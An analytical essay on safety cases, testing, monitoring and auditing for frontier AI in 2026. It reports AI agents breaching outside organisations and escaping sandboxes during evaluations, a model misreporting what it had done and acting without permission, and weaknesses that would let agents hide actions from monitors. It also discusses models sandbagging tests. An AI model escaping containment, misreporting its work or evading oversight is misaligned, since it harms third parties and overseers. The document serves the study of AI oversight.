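Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes relying mainly on the tests and monitoring that Dung and Mai left out. The name comes from the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model and then search for signs of misalignment with many methods in parallel, such as red teaming and studying the model's internals. If they find a sign, they look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change the process and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model for anything the earlier checks missed.

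Anthropic accepts that no single method is reliable enough, but expects that half a dozen good ones would together catch any dangerous model with roughly the abilities of a human expert. To evade them all, such a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal patterns that people can interpret, and also tell real opportunities from many artificial ones.

The essay argues that the bumpers are "largely-independent" but doesn't measure whether they are. Several could plausibly fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests might pass several behavioural checks because of that ability. Several of the methods also work better when a model's reasoning is readable, so they would all get worse if models stopped writing their reasoning down honestly.

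Repeating the cycle creates another problem, which the essay acknowledges. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, 89% produce a misaligned model that the bumpers catch, and 1% produce a misaligned model that evades them all. Developers keep retraining until a model passes, so the model that passes has a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. If only 1% of runs produced an aligned model and 1% still evaded the bumpers, the chance would be 1 in 2. A long series of failures is therefore a bad sign even if the next model passes, because it suggests that aligned models are rare. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent and varied bumpers could plausibly go through thousands of cycles safely, but says that with only two or three bumpers, even a handful of cycles could end badly.

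The essay proposes a good test for shared weaknesses. Researchers who know about every bumper would try to build a misaligned model that gets past all of them. If they succeed, they have found a weakness that all the bumpers share. If they fail, the evidence for safety is only indirect, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic acknowledges that the bumpers approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that it will probably stop working for systems far more capable than people. Anthropic argues that developers may not have time for anything better. If so, that is a reason to choose bumpers over slower research, but it doesn't show that a particular model is safe.

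### Criticism from safety engineering

Safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and some of them think AI researchers have adopted the term without doing most of the work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until its retirement, whereas AI researchers have mostly written arguments for why a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that planes are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the danger, not because the planes didn't crash in tests. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision somebody has already made.

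Their second complaint is about hazard analysis, the search for everything that could cause harm. In established practice, engineers identify hazards and assess risks first, and the safety case reflects that work. In the waterworks example, they would ask what happens in a flood before choosing which tests to run. AI researchers often begin with a few catastrophic outcomes, and Feakins and colleagues find their definitions inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues, for example, suggest that a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves unclear whether a model with a wrongly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides.

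#### A review of a real case

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, add that developers who write their own safety cases have conflicting incentives and are also prone to confirmation bias. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

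The reviewers looked for and found an example of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update went out through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls failed. A model with similar access might do as much damage with one bad change, so the claim that it would need exceptional stealth is doubtful. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm in its safety case, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any loss above $1 billion.

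DeepMind's argument also has a common cause of failure. It succeeds if Gemini lacks at least one of two abilities, but a model that deliberately underperformed could spoil the tests of both. The reviewers found no proof that Gemini hadn't done so. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't match top human stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it couldn't do so in real use.

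The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They praised its clear argument and thoughtful tests, and said its gaps reflect the state of the field.

#### Replies and repairs

One reply to the critics is that many of these documents are sketches meant to find out what research is missing. Anthropic said that none of its 2024 sketches fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage, and that writing them was still useful for identifying important research. A document that lists its own gaps is hardly paper safety, but this defence no longer applies once a developer uses such a sketch to justify a release.

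To counter bias, Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Arguing the other side could still reveal mistakes despite this history. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case deliberately tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three counter-cases. They recommend both practices for finding new doubts.

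Feakins and colleagues propose several repairs. Developers would keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what people are doing about it. They would remove hazards where they can, reduce the others, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. In the UK, the usual rule is to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Their example safety case covers two hazards, a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction and a model that pretends to be aligned, with separate controls for each during development, at deployment and afterwards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes applying an established method of hazard analysis to AI.

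These repairs would probably have caught the flood at the waterworks, but they do less for hazards that developers can name but can't measure. Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against deception as an example of reducing a risk, but evaluation awareness makes its benefit in real use uncertain. A hazard log would record that uncertainty without reducing it. The UK rule is also hard to apply to a risk of human extinction, because it requires weighing costs against a harm that seems to be infinite, as Feakins and colleagues observe.

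### Can anyone justify a number?

Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to every claim in the tree and combine the probabilities into an estimate of overall risk, as engineers have done for some NASA spacecraft. Anthropic's sketches also describe a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal conclusion, but they leave out the numbers and say that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

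Others doubt that such numbers mean much yet. The reviewers of DeepMind's case gave their verdicts in words because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They also thought the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing, which better calculations can't settle. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. A very low figure is also much harder to support than a moderate one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

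The largest difficulty is that a calculated risk assumes the argument behind it is sound. Allowing for mistakes gives

total risk = P(sound) × (risk if sound) + P(unsound) × (risk if unsound)

Suppose the calculated risk in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 10% if it does. The total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times the calculated figure. To justify an overall figure of even two in a million, reviewers would have to be 99.999% sure that the argument was sound. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence in an argument that assumes the list of hazards is complete and the safeguards are independent.

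Developers can justify numbers for some of the parts, as long as they state the conditions. For example, the waterworks could defend its figure of one in a million per day for ordinary readings. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a safety case should list its simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision at hand. That list should include the assumption that safeguards are independent, with the results of testing them in pairs as evidence.

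An overall number can also justify rejecting a system even when it couldn't justify approving one. If the hazards that developers can measure add up to a 0.2% risk and the limit is 0.1%, the system fails even if their list of hazards is incomplete, because any missing hazard can only raise the total.

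## Deciding whether to deploy, and keeping the tests safe

A calculated risk of 0.2% rules out a system only if someone has already set a lower limit and has the authority to enforce it. Otherwise the developers can see the result, decide it is acceptable, and deploy. Before testing starts, they need to agree on which results would stop a release, who can stop it, and which later changes to the model would make the results out of date. They also have to make sure that the tests don't cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as tests did several times in 2026.

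### Thresholds set in advance

Most large AI companies have published a safety policy. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies typically plan to run their evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment.

Developers should decide beforehand how many times they may run each test, as well as what counts as a pass. If a dangerous model fails a test 90% of the time, but developers can run the test up to five times and accept any pass, the model has a 41% chance of passing. Some of the agents in Anthropic's study of automated researchers cheated in a similar way, by resubmitting a method until it got a higher score by luck.

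A threshold also needs a measurement that tracks the danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, for capability thresholds shared by all companies. Each time a company's models were about to cross one, the company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI has found that this monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

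OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore gain a dangerous ability through better reasoning without crossing the threshold, unless OpenAI's other proposed evaluations detected it. OpenAI has published its own models' figures, but outsiders can't check them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

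### A small worked case

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies release gates to Antahkarana, a program that lets AI models take actions and improve themselves. A release gate is a set of automatic tests for a feature, which the developer writes before the feature itself. Each test checks a claim that a measurement could disprove. Every later change has to pass the tests for all the earlier features as well as its own. This rule might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, but only if one of the tests had involved a car stopped for a bus.

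The most important rule in Antahkarana concerns how a model gets to act:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. A learned component scores how risky the action is.
3. A separate part of the program, the control ring, decides whether to allow it. If so, the ring issues a token that is valid once, for that action only.
4. The part of the program that carries out actions refuses any action without a valid token.

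To check this, Soni built a simplified model of the program with 291 possible states. A checker went through all of them and found none in which an action went ahead without a token. Soni also gave the checker a deliberately broken version in which actions could bypass the ring, and it found the fault and the shortest sequence of steps leading to it. This serves the same purpose as planting a fault in an auditing game. A release also fails if the simplified model does not accept the actual program's recorded behaviour.

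Over six further releases, the number of tests grew from 122 to 563, and Soni reports that the original safety rules held unchanged. Another gate controls self-improvement. It let a small model adopt a strategy that raised its accuracy from 20% to 70%, and rejected a change that only made the model more confident.

The proof doesn't cover the component that scores risk. If that component gives a harmful action a low score, the ring issues a token and the action goes ahead, even though every rule that Soni proved still holds. The program blocked all 432 attacks in a test of planted instructions, but the attacks came from a fixed list and didn't adapt to its defences. Even if the attacks were independent, the rule of three would only give an upper bound of about 0.7% on the failure rate.

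Antahkarana may also tighten its own policy without human approval, but only a person can loosen it. This is sensible when doing nothing is safe, but if the agent at the waterworks kept blocking more of its own actions, it might stop adding chlorine.

Soni acknowledges that the proof is small and all the results are self-graded, and plans to invite outside attackers and to run the program for months against thresholds set in advance. Neither test had finished by July 2026. The case shows that one developer can write rules first and keep applying them as a program grows, but it doesn't show that anyone could write rules this precise for most of what a leading language model does.

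### When the tests cause harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their cyber abilities. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, in its *Brief independent investigation*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that passed between them, so their runs could not be treated as 1,200 independent trials.

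On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that code from one model ran on 15 outside systems. Google and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The article counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations, including US government websites. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

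A safety review at the end of testing would have come too late to prevent any of these breaches. If a model could cause a catastrophe, its developers need a safety argument before they first give it tools that could affect anything real, which may be long before they consider releasing it. Yet some rules apply mainly to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight.

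#### What a test environment needs

In its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live access to the internet. It now restricts what the model can do inside its sandbox (an isolated space for running programs), separates the sandbox from the computer it runs on, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. To test these barriers, it continually has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they aren't supposed to reach. Strong models are better for this than weak ones because a barrier that holds against last year's model may not hold against the one in training.

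Barriers can also fail because of a simple mistake. In September, after weeks of work on its defences, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models and had agents search for more weaknesses. They found several previously unknown ones, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

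Developers also need to monitor what happens inside the barriers. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors. It has also recommended storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter.

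Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the first detection. By November, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. People may still take much longer to decide to give the order. The same report describes an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This seems much safer for a boundary that no model should ever cross, because nobody has to decide first.

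#### Safe tests and realistic ones

Tests in an isolated environment are less like real use, so they can miss failures, and a model can more easily recognise them as tests. OpenAI says a useful evaluation should match real deployment in the kinds and length of tasks it includes.

One compromise is to let staff use the model before the public does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI withdrew access. The company built new tests from these incidents, started monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and believes the episode supports gradual deployment.

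David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published an essay in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks that fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act autonomously. He wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards, as nuclear power plants and busy airports do.

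Robinson's objection is convincing for catastrophes, which leave no chance to learn from the mistake. OpenAI's internal trial worked because the company could recover from the failures. Internal use is a good way to find failures of that kind, but developers should first limit the model's permissions so that they could also recover from the worst action it could take.

### Who can stop a model?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans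 to make training AI models safer* points out, and not the model's later deployment.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI would decide whether to go ahead with a training run. After the training team writes its safety case, someone outside the team writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a new problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company activates a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

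Several vetoes are better than one, but reviewers who rely on the same documents and work to the same deadline may miss the same unsafe runs. The dissent helps by giving them a second document. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management.

There is some evidence for that suggestion. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees told the New York Times that the company added no extra security. An OpenAI spokesman told the paper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels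 for raising them. The employees could report their concerns but couldn't stop the tests. OpenAI's guidelines would now make the leader of each training run directly responsible for its safety case, and take safety into account in performance reviews. That could help if reviewers reward leaders for stopping a run as well as for finishing one safely.

### Commitments and decisions in 2026

OpenAI has stopped work several times since July. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It paused work again in September, and at the end of that month it dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

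Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to carry on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. thezvi quotes these remarks and praises OpenAI for the decision and for being open about it. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

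This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a commercial release, but it doesn't show that the standard was strict enough for high-stakes use. The reasons Jain gave were based on a comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which had itself attempted supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations. If each model only has to be no worse than the last, serious faults can persist indefinitely.

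OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6. More training may be a reasonable fix for a model that doesn't ask permission often enough. It is riskier for deception, because it may only hide the problem, so OpenAI would need tests that it had kept out of that training.

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy before the incidents. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports.

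Under the new condition, Anthropic promises least when competition is closest, which is when it would be most tempted to cut corners. The condition may be more honest than a pledge the company would have broken under pressure, but it gives outsiders less to rely on. According to InfoCom, Anthropic still slowed down after the change. By December it had decided to delay the early training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident.

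OpenAI makes the related complaint that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could reduce this problem if companies face consequences for ignoring its standards.

### Outside checking

A company that tests its own models has an interest in the result, and outsiders usually can't see enough to check it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

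- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and less need to depend on the company's statements. They also look at risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

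They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Depending on the level, auditors might need access to the model's internals, the training process, staff, and records of the company's decisions and use of computing power. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises. Looking at the whole company matters because an auditor who had examined only OpenAI's models in early 2026 wouldn't have seen the emails about monitoring.

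Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. They also want a new review after a new release or a serious incident. OpenAI has committed to a slower schedule under European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company considers at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and revises a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration makes it riskier.

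#### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

Apollo will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are much more specific than a claim that the models are safe, and each could turn out to be false.

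OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is useful because readers will at least know that something is missing. But OpenAI still controls part of the evidence, so the arrangement is well short of AAL-4.

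A four-month assessment could also easily end after the models it examined were out of date, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release its successor in October. Claims about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models should stay accurate longer than claims about one model, if the company doesn't change its methods.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times. A developer that wants to rely on those safeguards in a safety case should have someone repeat the attacks.

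#### When audits become a duty

OpenAI says it arranged these evaluations to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Illinois will require audits by law from 2028. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promises to support state laws until Congress acts.

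A company can't drop a legal duty when a competitor catches up. But a legal duty could also turn audits into a formality, which worries Brundage and colleagues. They want audit firms to disclose their financial links with AI companies, and a separate body with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. They also want to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

### Do company frameworks create false confidence?

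Critics argue that these frameworks make companies look more in control than they are. A document with thresholds, vetoes and named committees resembles what an airline or a nuclear operator would produce, and readers may assume the evidence behind it is equally good. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases that developers write only once a model is finished. thezvi doubts that listing the remaining risks will ever capture them all. He thinks even fully applying OpenAI's guidelines wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though it would be a very large improvement on current practice. Robinson thinks the problem lies in the culture of AI companies and that new rules alone wouldn't solve it.

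In the companies' defence, OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases aren't yet as rigorous as those in aviation. Waiting for complete evidence would also have drawbacks. The August security work brought what OpenAI calls "great cost and delays to frontier research", and delays make people wait longer for better models that would benefit them. If only careful companies wait, less careful ones may take the lead. OpenAI also argues that competition gives users more choice and keeps power from becoming concentrated.

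Partial evidence is usually better than none, but that depends on how the developers use it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and passing a weak test would reduce this to 5%. If the developers were going to release the model anyway, the test can only help, because it might reveal the danger. But if they would have held the model back without the test, and release it because it passed, they take a 5% risk they would otherwise have avoided. The critics' worry is justified whenever a framework leads a company to release something it would otherwise have kept back. This is another reason to fix the threshold first, since 10% and 5% are both too high if the limit is 0.1%.

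Whether a delay is justified also depends on how bad the failure could be. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and tries to minimize incidents along the way. Heelan thinks companies should train models this way only if they can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else's systems. thezvi would accept some interference if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if the damage might be catastrophic.

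That distinction seems right, because a company can compensate a business for a day's disruption but nobody can compensate for a catastrophe. An imperfect framework may therefore be enough when nothing worse than disruption could happen. If a developer wants to accept a risk of catastrophe on the grounds that delay would be worse, it should have to support that claim with evidence too, and let someone who wouldn't profit from the release check it.
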